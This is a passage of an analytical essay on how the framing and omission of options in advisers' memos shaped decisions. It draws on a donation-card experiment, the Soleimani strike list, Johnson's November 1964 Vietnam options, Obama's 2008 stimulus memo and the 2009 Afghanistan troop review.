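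Position also matters when people choose between amounts of money. In *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters* (2019), Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues had 550 participants choose between lotteries set out in ordered lists. Changing which options fell in the middle of a list changed how willing participants seemed to take risks. The researchers judged this effect large enough to matter economically.

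In the largest test, a field experiment reported in *The (Un)compromise Effect*, Ekström (2018) worked with a Chicago hospital that was asking 63,494 people for donations. Each person received one of three reply cards at random. The first suggested $10, $50 or $100. The second added $250 and $500, which moved $100 from the top of the list to the middle. The third suggested only $10 and $500. Every card also had a blank for another amount.

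The share of people giving exactly $100 nearly tripled, from 0.04 percent with the first card to 0.12 percent with the second. That sounds like a large effect, but only 241 people gave anything at all. Ekström's percentages translate into these numbers of gifts:

| Amounts on the card | Letters | Under $100 | Exactly $100 | Over $100 | All donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $50, $100 | 19,595 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 45 |
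| $10, $50, $100, $250, $500 | 21,952 | 44 | 26 | 27 | 97 |
| $10, $500 | 21,947 | 45 | 27 | 27 | 99 |

Among gifts of $100 or less, the share at exactly $100 rose from 27 percent (8 of 30) to 37 percent (26 of 70). This comparison best fits the definition of the compromise effect, but with so few gifts the difference could easily be chance. Most of the apparent tripling in $100 gifts came from people who would otherwise have given nothing. Ekström suggests that some people who wanted to give $100 gave nothing when $100 looked like the extreme. The equivalent for a drafter would be an executive who rejects the whole memo because the favored option is the biggest one in it.

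The tripling is also probably an overestimate. The hospital ran one appeal in the spring, when equal numbers of people got each card, and one in the fall, when only a fifth got the first card. Ekström's charts imply that people gave $100 several times as often in the fall, so the pooled figures make the first card look worse than it was. He found the same pattern within each appeal, so the uneven split does not explain the whole difference between the cards.

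The third card had no middle option, and nine in ten of its donors wrote in their own amount, yet $100 was as popular as on the second card. People apparently used $10 and $500 to judge what a normal gift was. Ekström connects this to economic models in which people don't know how much of something they want but know their tastes are about average, so they reasonably pick the middle of whatever range they see. A minister who crosses out all the figures in a submission and writes in her own may still be taking her idea of a moderate figure from the officials' range.

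Three studies in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) supported the prediction that people see an option with equal ratings on each attribute as the compromise, even when it doesn't lie between the others. A drafter who scores the options in a table, as Berlin recommended, could make the favored one look moderate by giving it a six for both cost and speed, beside rivals with a nine and a three.

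### Experienced readers

Ekström's donors were deciding how much of their own money to give to a hospital, and a poor choice would have done them little harm. An executive has more at stake, has advisers to consult and has seen hundreds of options memos. Higher stakes should make her read more carefully, but she may still have no independent idea of how many troops a war needs, in which case she has to rely largely on the range in the memo. She can also put off the decision, and Ekström cites work by Ravi Dhar and Simonson showing that the compromise effect weakens when people are free to choose nothing.

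Some executives may not prefer the middle option. Simonson, Aner Sela and Sanjay Sood (2017) treat avoiding extremes as a habit people fall back on while working out what they want. In a passage quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, they argue that people in some cultures are likely to see this habit as a weakness in a decision-maker. A president who wants to look decisive might also see choosing the middle option as weak.

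Experienced readers can also recognize the device. Early in 2009 Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, reviewed policy on Afghanistan for Barack Obama and presented a middle option to the president's senior national security advisers. Bob Woodward wrote that everyone recognized it "for the stunt it was". Recognizing the device does not necessarily end its use, though. A former White House official quoted by The National Interest said that when a president is known to split the difference, a commander who believes a mission needs 50,000 troops will ask for 100,000, expecting the White House to halve the number. This is the same spiral as in the flood-defense example, and after a few rounds neither side can treat the middle figure as an honest estimate.

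### When the president picks the extreme

The device also depends on the executive rejecting the extremes. In late December 2019, an Iranian-backed militia fired missiles at an American base in Kirkuk, Iraq, and the Pentagon gave Donald Trump a list of possible responses. One was to kill General Qassem Soleimani, who commanded Iran's Quds Force and was the second most powerful figure in the country. The New York Times reported that officials had "tacked on" this choice mainly to make the others seem reasonable, according to a summary in The Week. According to an account carried by Firstpost, Pentagon officials had often done this with improbable options in the wars since 2001, and they did not expect Trump to take this one.

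Trump at first rejected killing Soleimani and on December 28 approved airstrikes on the militia, which killed about two dozen of its members. If officials had meant to steer him toward something moderate, they had succeeded. Then supporters of the militia stormed the outer perimeter of the American embassy in Baghdad. Trump watched on television, grew angrier and on January 2 ordered the strike on Soleimani. The moderate option had made things worse, and the extreme one was still available. Experiments in which people choose only once cannot capture the risk that a decision maker will return to the extreme option after the moderate one fails.

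The option may not have been only a straw man. The Times relied on unnamed defense and administration officials, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon Officials Stunned by Trump's Order on Soleimani* noted, and officials who regretted the outcome had a motive to say they had never meant the option seriously. Al-Monitor's *Pentagon pushed back internally on strike against Iranian military leader* (2020) reported that Pentagon officials were split over the strike in the days before it, which suggests that some wanted it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Vice President Mike Pence reportedly pushed for it too. One office may add an option as padding while another hopes the president will choose it.

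Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly defended the operation. On January 7, he replied to critics of the killing that the United States did not want to start a war but was prepared to finish one. In that reply, he did not explain why the option had been on the list.

In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, Friend, Karlin and DeJonge Schulman argued that bad military options should not reach any president's desk. Their rule would have prevented this accident, but it would also let officials decide which options are bad. Officials who think an option is reckless can instead list it, recommend against it and spell out the likely consequences. Once Trump had chosen, top military officials were immediately alarmed about Iranian retaliation, and they should have warned of it when they first listed the option.

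## What choice did Lyndon Johnson get on Vietnam in November 1964?

On November 1, 1964, two days before the presidential election, communist guerrillas shelled the American air base at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam, killing four Americans and destroying five bombers. Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate, but he appointed a Working Group of the National Security Council to review the whole policy on Vietnam. The Vietnam papers of that November, in which the middle option was C, went through a month of drafts and meetings. Surviving records show how the choices changed before they reached Johnson. *Military Pressures Against NVN* (North Vietnam), a chapter of the Pentagon Papers, covers the episode.

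William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, chaired the group. John McNaughton represented the Pentagon's civilians, Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Harold Ford represented the CIA. They reported to the "Principals", the senior officials who would make a recommendation to Johnson, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother.

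Much was already settled when the group first met on November 3. NSAM 288, a directive from earlier that year, had committed the United States to an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. By September, officials had broadly agreed that they would eventually have to put military pressure on the North.

Even so, officials had written down a wider range of choices in October. George Ball sent Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy a long memo with four options, the last of which was to work for a political settlement. William Bundy followed with a 42-page paper that he said contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the two papers, Bundy listed five options:

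- continue present policies
- put systematic military pressure on the North
- continue, but wink at talks among the Vietnamese themselves
- continue, but take the initiative in negotiating
- continue, but make a believable threat of force and then negotiate

Officials did not formally discuss either paper until November 7, when both became part of the Working Group's material. Ball later said that Johnson did not read Ball's memo until early 1965.

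### The aims and the intelligence

William Bundy's first draft on American aims included a fallback in case South Vietnam could not be saved. The United States would hold on long enough to strengthen other parts of Asia, do enough to keep its standing as the main helper against communism, and persuade Asian governments that South Vietnam had failed for special local reasons. In his November 8 draft, Bundy explained that a fallback deserved thought because the United States could guarantee a non-communist South Vietnam only if it was ready to defeat North Vietnam and probably China, which could mean a ground war on the scale of Korea and possibly nuclear weapons.

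Mustin replied that the Joint Chiefs had no fallback position in Southeast Asia. He called the talk of local reasons "sour grapes", said other countries would see through it, and thought Bundy had exaggerated the risks of trying to win. The final version kept the wording of the fallback aims, but the group now proposed to weigh only the drawbacks of accepting them. It also reduced the warning about Korea and nuclear weapons to "some risks" of a larger war. The section on aims therefore described the drawbacks of giving up in far more detail than those of going on.

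Mustin did not get everything he wanted. The group called the domino theory, which held that the neighboring countries would fall in turn, "over-simplified", and the Chiefs refused to endorse the section. But the fallback aims never became options. According to the Pentagon's historians, they would have meant either capping the number of Americans in South Vietnam while building up a stronger base elsewhere, perhaps in Thailand, or conducting a short, conspicuous bombing campaign, followed by a compromise settlement when it failed. The group rejected both courses before fully exploring them.

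The intelligence estimate changed too, though less. A panel from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department first reported that the basic sources of communist strength in South Vietnam were in the South itself. Even a badly damaged North could keep the insurgency going at a lower level, so bombing would work only if it broke Hanoi's will, and the panel doubted that it would. Mustin found this too "negative". He argued that the North's capacity to send help was a better target than its will, and that a modest reduction in that capacity might turn the war.

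The final estimate still said that success depended mainly on Hanoi's will, but it gave more weight to the physical damage bombing would do. The panel had also written that Hanoi thought the election had given Johnson more "policy flexibility". Mustin took this to suggest that the United States might now accept humiliation, and the group replaced it with a bland sentence about new military or diplomatic initiatives.

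*Military Pressures Against NVN* presents these changes as concessions to Mustin. Harold Ford, who represented the CIA and had no obvious reason to defend the Chiefs, saw the result differently. On November 21, Ford (1964) told the agency's director in *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers (W/Attachment)* that the papers' intelligence judgments seemed generally sound and "untrammeled by policy wish". Three senior CIA colleagues agreed. The editing softened a pessimistic estimate, but Johnson's advisers could still have learned from the edited version that bombing would probably not make Hanoi give in.

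### Options A, B and C

William Bundy and McNaughton drafted the options paper, according to the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*. It contained three options, down from five in Bundy's October paper, and omitted the two that relied on negotiation without new military action. The remaining three then became more alike.

| Option | As first drafted | By the end of November |
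|---|---|---|
| A | Continue current operations, with reprisals for major attacks. No talks unless the North accepts American terms first. | The same, with the possibility of low-level pressure on the North, up to strikes on its supply routes. |
| B | Heavy and increasing attacks on the North. Talks likely at some point, while the bombing continues. | Attacks at a faster and less flexible pace. No talks for as long as the United States can avoid them. |
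| C | Milder attacks and a declared willingness to negotiate. The attacks stop when talks begin. | Stronger attacks on a wider set of targets. The United States demands all its aims from the outset. |

By the time the Principals saw the paper, every option included pressure on the North, and none offered terms Hanoi might realistically accept. The group acknowledged that one version of the demands under Option B amounted to "virtual unconditional surrender". If other countries forced the United States into a conference before the North had given in, the group advised it to take a position the communists were unlikely to accept. The conference would soon break up, and the bombing could resume. Robert Johnson of the State Department, another member, complained that the tougher Option C was now little different from B.

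The Pentagon's historians could only guess at why this happened. They thought the drafters, most of whom favored Option C, might have toughened it so that it would survive in a government reluctant to compromise. They also suspected that the drafters had made B harsher partly to discourage senior officials from choosing it. That would make B close to a straw man, and the Chiefs treated it as one. Other members of the group had attributed B to the Chiefs, who said it was not a valid statement of any authoritative military view they knew of. The Chiefs wanted heavy bombing that the president could stop once he had achieved his aims.

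The Chiefs then listed five alternatives of their own. The first was to end American commitments and withdraw as gracefully as possible, which they said the group had implied in its paper but never identified as a separate option. The Chiefs were the only office commenting on the paper to point out this omission, although they opposed withdrawal more than any of the others did.

The group's assessment put Option C in the middle, where the compromise effect would also have helped it. The group saw little hope in Option A. It thought B had the best chance of success but also the highest risk of a major war, perhaps with China. It considered C safer than B and more likely than A to achieve at least part of what the United States wanted. Still, it expected little from C: at best, Hanoi might pretend to comply and wait to subvert the South later, while the best outcome under B was a real settlement.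 The historians concluded that the group preferred C more for its methods than for its likely results.

Ford thought C would probably stall without a clear result, and asked whether the United States would then keep moving up the list of attacks "in search of elusive victory". He wanted the group to look harder at a stronger version of A. In the CIA memo *Vietnam*, dated November 25, 1964, his colleague Ray Cline, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, complained of "the fog of medieval scholasticism" around the debate and argued for bombing in phases. The drafters therefore did not silence a united opposition at the CIA.

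### The meeting of November 19

Johnson heard about the options while the planners were still working on them. On November 19, Rusk told him that they were considering three broad alternatives, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964). The first was "a negotiated settlement on any basis obtainable". The second was a sharp increase in military pressure, and the third was an "in between" course that combined more pressure with open channels to the other side.

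Johnson asked to hear the three options again, and William Bundy described them. Option A was to continue the present policy, with reprisals for any further attacks like the one at Bien Hoa. Option B was a "hard/fast squeeze" on North Vietnam, and Option C was a slow, controlled squeeze meant to bring about negotiations. A negotiated settlement was no longer among the options, and the memorandum does not record Johnson or anyone else remarking on its absence.

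Bundy probably did not remove the option on the spot. His draft summary of November 17 already had the three options he described, so Rusk seems to have misdescribed a paper that his own department was writing. The closest the draft came to a settlement was a passage under Option A on what to do if South Vietnamese leaders opened talks themselves. The United States could stand aside, or "seek to cover a retreat" by accepting a conference. A president who heard only Bundy's one-sentence version of Option A could not have known about these choices.

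McGeorge Bundy then told Johnson that working-level staff were concentrating more and more on Option C, and would continue to unless Johnson indicated otherwise. McNamara added that work on B was also well advanced. McGeorge Bundy said the "devil's advocate" exercise, a persuasive case for negotiating and withdrawing, had not advanced. Rusk and William Bundy replied that Ball had made some progress, but someone noted that Ball had been busy with other assignments. Ball was in the room, but the memorandum records no comment from him.

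Rusk assured Johnson that they would not let "irresistible momentum" build up behind any one option. Johnson's only recorded request was that they make no firm decisions without the military, because he could not face the leaders of Congress on such a subject unless he had consulted the relevant officers. James Thomson wrote the memorandum five days later and may have left things out. But by his account, Johnson learned that the work was moving toward Option C and that nobody had finished the case for leaving, and he did not ask for either to change.

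### What reached Johnson on December 1

The Principals met on November 24 and soon dismissed Option A. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favored B, while McNamara, Rusk and the Bundy brothers favored C. Ball asked whether bombing the North could directly improve the situation in the South, and McNamara said it could not unless it reduced the flow of men and supplies. Ball also doubted that B or C would make the Saigon government perform better, and he objected when the others decided that losing South Vietnam would be more serious than the Working Group had said.

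Three days later Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, returned with a bleak report and proposed combining Option A with the first stages of C. The Principals turned this into a two-phase plan. In the first phase, lasting about 30 days, the United States would slightly increase its current operations and press Saigon to reform. In the second, it would bomb the North with gradually increasing force. The Principals dropped the early offer to negotiate, which had distinguished C from B, and planned instead to wait for signs that Hanoi was weakening.

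Wheeler worried that Johnson would not hear the military's view. At a meeting on November 28, which Ball missed, Wheeler insisted that someone tell the president that the Chiefs unanimously wanted faster and harder action. The CIA's *Meeting on Southeast Asia, 1100 hours, 28 November* (1964), an account by the agency's acting director, also describes Rusk warning the others not to back Johnson into a corner. McGeorge Bundy said Johnson had already discussed the options and was generally familiar with them.

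William Bundy's draft for the president summarized the Chiefs' alternative, but someone removed the summary around the time of the last meeting on November 30. The Pentagon's historians learned this from handwritten changes to the draft but could not be sure who had made them. The paper now presented what they called "a united front". Other changes made it less binding on Johnson. In one passage, for example, a request that he take a step became a request that he be prepared to take it.

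On December 1 Johnson met the Principals for two and a half hours. The surviving notes contain no sign that they debated the overall plan. He asked mainly how to get South Vietnam's quarreling leaders to work together and how to get more help from allies. He approved the first phase, which included armed reconnaissance flights over Laos and more South Vietnamese raids along the North's coast. He accepted the second phase only in principle, and he told Taylor to make clear in Saigon that it depended on a government able to handle a wider war. The historians had no access to the White House files, so they reconstructed the decision from notes and later instructions.

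Johnson had committed himself to very little. The flights over Laos amounted to two missions a week, with four aircraft each, and the North apparently noticed nothing new until well into January. On Christmas Eve, guerrillas bombed an American officers' billet in Saigon and killed two Americans. Taylor and the Chiefs asked for the kind of reprisal the plan allowed, and the administration refused.

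But support for the second phase grew during the delay. American envoys had told allied governments to expect strikes on the North, which made the strikes harder to cancel. By the end of January, Taylor, McNaughton and William Bundy all wanted to go ahead whatever Saigon did. Johnson went ahead in February, although the South Vietnamese had not met his condition.

### McNamara's memo of July 1965

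By the following summer, American combat troops were fighting in South Vietnam. On July 20, 1965, McNamara sent Johnson a memo with three options: cut losses and withdraw, hold at about the existing level of 75,000 troops, or expand quickly. He recommended expanding to about 175,000 troops by the fall.

This time the president's written options included withdrawal, though McNamara described it as a humiliation. McNamara argued that continuing the present policy would only postpone a choice between withdrawal and an emergency expansion that might come too late. Nitze had dismissed the option of continuing existing policy in much the same way in NSC-68. McNamara favored the largest option on his list, so he was not relying on the appeal of a middle option.

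Johnson had more say over this paper than its options suggest. He heard Ball argue for withdrawal in person the next day. On July 27 he himself presented five options to the National Security Council, from all-out bombing to going home, and chose to send the troops without a national mobilization. He announced an increase to 125,000 troops, with more to follow, and rejected McNamara's recommendation to call up the reserves. Johnson had reversed the Option B tactic by placing his own choice between extremes for his advisers.

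### Was Johnson boxed in?

*Military Pressures Against NVN* concludes that officials in November 1964 compromised on a lowest common denominator, "thereby precluding any real Presidential choice among viable options". A caveat in the same chapter weakens this conclusion. The chapter's historians could not tell how far the Working Group had narrowed the options to suit what it believed Johnson wanted, and they thought it likely that some guidance was coming from the White House. McGeorge Bundy was in a good position to provide that guidance, since he saw Johnson regularly and sat with the Principals.

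Later historians have mostly given Johnson a larger part. Gelb had directed the Pentagon Papers, yet in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) he and Betts argued that the decision-making system had worked. In their account, presidents heard pessimistic forecasts and a range of views, and knowingly chose the least they thought necessary to avoid defeat. Gelb and Betts blamed the aim of not losing South Vietnam, which presidents and officials shared. The Working Group's papers support their claim about the forecasts, but give less support to their claim about the range of views, because the group stopped examining the alternatives to that aim almost as soon as Mustin objected.

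Larry Berman studied the July decision in *Planning a Tragedy* (1982) and concluded that Johnson had used the debate to win acceptance for a course he had already chosen. Fredrik Logevall went further in *Choosing War* (1999), arguing that Johnson could have left Vietnam after his landslide victory, when many allied governments and leading senators privately doubted the war. He argued that Johnson chose to fight largely to protect his own credibility and that of his party and country. On this view, Johnson was mainly responsible for the missing option in November, because his advisers knew he did not want it.

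H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) comes closest to describing a president whose advisers controlled what he was told. McMaster blamed McNamara for keeping the Chiefs' views from Johnson, and the Chiefs for failing to insist on them. The summary that was dropped from the draft of November 30 fits this account. But McMaster also blamed Johnson for wanting his advisers' agreement more than their honest advice. Wheeler, moreover, attended the December 1 meeting and could have spoken up.

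The meeting of November 19 is the best evidence against the claim that the drafters left Johnson no choice. He could have demanded another option before the paper was final, which the minister in Romer and Rosenthal's model cannot do, and McGeorge Bundy practically invited him to. He may have kept quiet because he was content with Option C, or because Rusk had just promised him that nothing was settled. If he had asked for the case for a settlement, Rusk, McNamara or McGeorge Bundy could have given him Ball's October memo, which they had all had for six weeks, without waiting for Ball to finish his new one.

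## What was left out of Barack Obama's papers on the stimulus and Afghanistan?

In December 2008, Barack Obama received a paper on the economic crisis from which an adviser had cut the largest stimulus option. Like Johnson, who had not asked for the option his advisers dropped, Obama did not ask for a larger option than the paper offered. In the autumn of 2009, he received a paper on troops for Afghanistan and complained that it gave him only one real choice.

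### Romer's $1.8 trillion

Lawrence Summers, the incoming director of the National Economic Council, sent Obama the 57-page economic memo dated December 15, 2008, five weeks before Obama took office. Christina Romer, the incoming chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and Peter Orszag, the incoming budget director, contributed. The memo covered banks, carmakers and foreclosures as well as the stimulus, a package of tax cuts and government spending meant to end the recession. Ryan Lizza of The New Yorker published it in January 2012. A month later Scheiber (2012), in *The Memo that Larry Summers Didn't Want Obama to See*, published an earlier draft, so anyone can compare the two.

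Romer had estimated the output gap, the difference between what the economy was producing and what it could produce at full employment. She wrote in the draft that closing it by early 2011 would take a package of about $1.8 trillion over two years. The final version of this passage is very similar but omits her paragraph.

| Stage | Size of the stimulus | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Romer's draft | $1.7–1.8 trillion to close the whole gap | The published draft |
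| Romer's revision, the weekend before delivery | About $600 billion, $850 billion or $1.2 trillion | Scheiber's interviews |
| Final memo, December 15 | Mainly about $600 billion or $850 billion | The published memo |
| Meeting with Obama, December 16 | Agreement on nearly $800 billion | Participants' recollections |

The two texts prove that the figure disappeared, but the account of how comes from Scheiber's interviews. He reports that Romer showed Summers her estimate late in the week before the memo was due, and he dismissed it as impractical. She took a day or two to work out a compromise of $1.2 trillion. Summers at first led her to believe that all three of her revised options would go to Obama. Then, with less than 24 hours left, he told her he was inclined to cut the largest. She protested but gave way, because he had far more experience in government and she was reluctant to second-guess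 him on politics.

### Summers's reasons

According to Scheiber, Summers agreed with Romer that a bigger stimulus was almost certainly better. But he expected Congress to reject $1.2 trillion, and he knew that Obama's political aides thought anything close to a trillion dollars was hopeless. He called the figure "nonplanetary", his word for ludicrous, and told Romer, "People will think we don't get it." Summers would have been glad to see Obama choose the $1.2 trillion option, but he cut it because he feared that he and Romer would lose their credibility. Officials in the agenda-control model, by contrast, hide options that the minister would like better than theirs.

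The memo gives other reasons for caution. *Barack Obama, Post-Partisan, Meets Washington Gridlock* (2012) quotes Lizza's observation that it barely mentioned Congress. The economist Paul Krugman, who read the memo at Lizza's request, made a similar point in Truthout's *Memo Sheds Light on Debate Surrounding US Stimulus*. As he read it, Summers's team argued that too large a package would harm the economy by alarming financial markets, and assumed they could go back to Congress if the package proved too small. Jared Bernstein, another administration economist, later admitted that he, Summers and many others had been wrong to think adding money would be easier than subtracting it. Krugman thought the memo read like several people's work imperfectly joined, so the argument about markets may not have been Summers's own.

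The team also had a practical objection to a $1.2 trillion package. Keith Hennessey, writing for the Hoover Institution, quoted their warning that "we can only generate about $225 billion of actual spending on priority investments" over two years. Tax cuts and aid to state governments would have to make up most of the rest. The objection was fair, and Summers could have included it alongside the $1.2 trillion figure. Instead, Obama read the reasons for caution without Romer's estimate of how far a smaller package would fall short.

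If Summers left out the larger figure mainly for political reasons, he made a judgment that Obama was at least as well placed to make. Orszag opposed the figure but later told Scheiber that it should have been in the memo, because the president should see anything a senior member of the economic team wants to put to him, along with the pros and cons. According to Daily Kos, ABC News reported that Orszag leaked Romer's draft.

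### Would a larger figure have helped?

Obama knew about the crisis and the case for spending more. According to Klein (2011), in *Financial crisis and stimulus*, his political adviser David Axelrod had told Romer to show Obama, without softening the news, how bad the economy would get. The memo also listed the advice of outside economists, and The Fiscal Times' *Most Economists Told Obama to Pursue Bigger Stimulus* took its headline from that list. At the meeting on December 16, Romer mentioned that she would prefer more than a trillion dollars, and Summers acknowledged that bigger would be better.

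But they said this only in passing, and one team member who was there did not remember it being discussed. Romer recalled that the team's priority was to get Obama to accept a plan as large as $800 billion. Scheiber concluded that neither the memo nor the meeting would have led Obama to suspect that $800 billion might be a trillion dollars too little.

Cutting the $1.2 trillion option also made the $850 billion one the largest of the main choices. It had been in the middle of Romer's list, where the compromise effect might have helped it. Obama settled close to it anyway, so the cut did little visible harm to the cause Summers and Romer shared.

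Matthew Yglesias defended Summers's tactics in Slate's *Why $1.8 Trillion Was Never on the Table* (2012). Orszag and Timothy Geithner, the incoming Treasury secretary, worried about frightening the markets, and leading Democrats had not agreed that large deficits were the right response to the recession. Yglesias thought that if Romer and Summers had asked for $1.8 trillion, Obama and his political aides might have dismissed them as cranks and turned to cutting the deficit even sooner.

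The journalist Jonathan Chait pointed out that the final size of the stimulus depended on three senators, Ben Nelson, Olympia Snowe and Arlen Specter, who were pressing to limit its cost. He also thought an opening bid of $1.8 trillion might have shifted the debate and made about $1.5 trillion the centrist position. Scheiber, in *So Obama Sees the Romer Memo, Then What?*, conceded that Obama could not have passed $1.8 trillion. But he suspected that a president who knew his stimulus was a trillion dollars short would have given stimulus a higher priority for the rest of his term. Common Dreams' *How Larry Summers' Memo Hobbled Obama's Stimulus Plan* (2012) went further and treated the memo as the "smoking gun" that explained both the weak stimulus and the early turn to deficit reduction.

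Obama's own behavior counts against the stronger versions of this claim. In Lizza's account, which Hennessey quotes, Obama pressed at the December meeting for an inspiring "moon shot" such as a national smart grid, not for a larger stimulus. Romer and others explained that such a project would cost too much and do too little in the short term. The following February, his advisers gave him two ways to make room for $60 billion of additions, a third of it for high-speed trains he wanted. He could ask Congress to drop a $70 billion tax provision that was useless as stimulus but important to House leaders, or he could cut $60 billion of highly stimulative spending. He cut the spending, putting other goals ahead of stimulus even though nothing had been left out of the memo this time.

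### McChrystal's three options

General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009, a few months after Obama had approved 21,000 more troops. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told him to spend 60 days on an assessment and then say what he needed. Brand's *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign* (2013) traces the work that led to the troop request. Brand was the command's historian in Kabul but was kept out of the small planning group, so he relied on later interviews with the planners and notes that one of them took.

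On July 8, McChrystal asked his planners how many troops he would need for each of three aims: rapid success, slow progress, and just holding on. Six days later, he gave them a list of force packages to study instead. On September 25, he presented the three resulting options to his superiors at Ramstein in Germany. All three served the same strategy of protecting the Afghan population from the insurgents.

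The planners started from a historical rule of thumb that a successful campaign needs about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Afghanistan, that meant about 480,000, but the country had only about 200,000 Afghan and foreign forces. Nobody could add 280,000 in a year, so the planners looked for the smallest force that might stop the insurgents while the Afghan army and police grew. They arrived at 235,000, or 35,000 more. They turned this into four combat brigades with about 32,000 troops, plus 11,000 trainers and support troops, a total of 43,000. The planners had told regional commanders to ask for the bare minimum, and the commanders' requests totaled about 45,000.

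McChrystal rated sending only the 11,000 trainers and support troops as high risk, and sending 43,000 as moderate risk. But under the planners' own model, an increase of 35,000 was high risk, and they lowered the risk rating of the 43,000 option by one grade partly on professional judgment. An executive who saw only the ratings could not have known how much of the difference was judgment.

The third option was to send eight brigades in addition to the 11,000. General David Petraeus, McChrystal's superior at Central Command, had suggested it, but almost nobody involved thought Obama could accept it. It also had little practical value, because only one brigade could deploy every three months. This plan and the 43,000 plan were therefore identical for the first year, and McChrystal expected to have no more than 18 months to show progress.

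Still, Petraeus had a respectable reason for adding it. The planners had been calling the 43,000 option "fully resourced", although by their own calculations it fell far short. Brand also reports their view that planners should not omit a legitimate option because they assume it would require too much. Orszag would have agreed, but Summers had left out an option for that reason.

Obama's civilian and military advisers added more options during the autumn:

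| Additional troops | Sponsor | Purpose or fate |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | McChrystal's paper | Trainers and support only |
| 43,000, often rounded to 40,000 | McChrystal, backed by Petraeus and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Protect the main population centers |
| Eight brigades plus support, roughly 85,000 | Suggested by Petraeus | The same strategy across more of the country |
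| No set number | Vice President Joe Biden | A "light footprint" against terrorists, which McChrystal's staff studied and rejected |
| 20,000, later 25,000 | General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, working with Biden | A "hybrid" of hunting insurgents and training Afghan forces |
| 30,000–35,000, called Option 2A | Gates | Obama chose its lowest figure |

In early November, Obama's own review team was also working with a list of about 40,000, about 30,000, and 20,000 to 25,000.

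### The complaint of November 11

On November 11, Obama met his national security team for the eighth time. Outside the Beltway's *Woodward* quotes Bob Woodward's account of the meeting from the Washington Post. "You have given me one option," Obama told the military leaders, adding that they had agreed to come back with three. Mullen protested that they had tried to present a range. Obama replied that everyone had already acknowledged that two of the options weren't close to feasible, and that the other two were variations on the 40,000-troop option. After a silence, Mullen conceded the point.

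By Woodward's account, Mullen also tried to keep the 20,000-troop hybrid option from the president. When he learned of it, he told Cartwright, "We're not providing that." Obama found out anyway because Biden had helped develop it. Without Biden, Cartwright would have had to go around his own chairman to get the option to Obama.

Journalists who described the same meeting in 2009 emphasized a different grievance. The Gazette's *In review of Afghan strategy, Obama held out for faster surge* reports that Obama was irritated because he had asked for a plan to send troops in and bring them out quickly. In the Star-Bulletin's *Inside the Situation Room* (2009), he holds up a chart showing reinforcements arriving over 18 months and staying for years, and says, "I want this pushed to the left." He had also seen a budget memo that put the cost of a larger presence at $1 trillion over ten years.

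McChrystal's secrecy may have contributed to the slow timetable. He feared leaks, so he kept most of the military's deployment experts out of the work. One planner who had organized an earlier buildup said he had to give his best guesses on questions that only those experts could answer. The experts first met to work on the plan on October 26, just over two weeks before Obama saw the charts.

The two complaints are compatible, and Obama may well have made both. But the evidence for the exact words is weaker than it looks. Woodward (2010) says in *Obama's Wars* that he relied mainly on written records, such as meeting notes and memos, and on more than 100 people, most of whom he agreed not to name. He took most of the dialogue from the records and the rest from participants, but readers usually can't tell which lines came from which. White House aides supplied some of the notes, and they had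 an interest in showing a president who stood up to his generals. McChrystal's planners, who were proud of their work, gave Brand a much more flattering picture of the options.

### Goals first or options first?

Mullen later explained, "I didn't see any other path." The military's case was that Obama had already chosen the aims. His first review, in early 2009, had endorsed counterinsurgency, and McChrystal's planners had calculated the smallest force they thought could carry it out. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Howell, who led the planning group, told Brand that almost all of the White House's questions had been about resources. Biden's proposal, by contrast, challenged how the military was going to fight. On this view, Obama wanted the same results with fewer troops, and planners could not honestly offer him that.

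Obama's complaint makes more sense if he was still deciding what the aims should be. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) found that this misunderstanding recurs between presidents and the military. Officers learn to wait for a clear goal and then plan in detail how to reach it, but presidents want to know what each goal would require before they choose one. General Martin Dempsey, who later chaired the Joint Chiefs, said elected officials ask for options first and then "reverse-engineer objectives", while the military starts with objectives.

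Time pressure makes this worse because a detailed plan can take weeks or months. Planners often complete one preferred course of action and add less developed "high" and "low" variants. The president then sees three options with the same goal, which look much like one favored option and two meant to be rejected, even if nobody intended to deceive him. McChrystal's paper fits this pattern well, since he replaced his three aims with different amounts of force within a week.

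Davidson and colleagues also found that civilians and officers mean different things by risk. Civilians tend to assume that sending fewer troops exposes fewer people to danger. Officers believe a larger force wins faster and loses fewer soldiers, and their training encourages them to request too many troops rather than too few. A president may therefore suspect a commander of manipulation when the commander thinks he is being prudent.

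Dempsey later showed that the military could write a paper whose options had different goals. He sent the Senate Armed Services Committee a short public letter on the civil war in Syria with five military options, each with its own goal, costs and risks. But the letter followed about two years of planning, while McChrystal had 60 days for his assessment and only a few more weeks before he presented his troop request.

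This explanation does not account for everything that happened in 2009. Mullen understood the hybrid well enough to withhold it. According to Woodward, Cartwright also tried to discuss it with Petraeus late in the review and pointed out that it borrowed from Petraeus's own methods in Iraq. Petraeus told him, "You don't understand," and ended the conversation. Petraeus may have been right that the hybrid would fail, but he and Mullen treated it as both a misunderstanding about aims and a threat to their recommendation.

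### Plan B and the 30,000

Obama eventually got another option by asking his commanders what they would do if Congress refused to pay for the 40,000 troops they wanted. He asked this at a meeting in late November, after Rahm Emanuel, his chief of staff, raised the difficulty of getting money from Congress. In Woodward's account, Petraeus did not answer at first. McChrystal said he would go to "Plan B", which meant pulling back to the main population centers, training Afghan forces and continuing to attack the insurgents' sanctuaries. Cartwright said this was essentially the hybrid.

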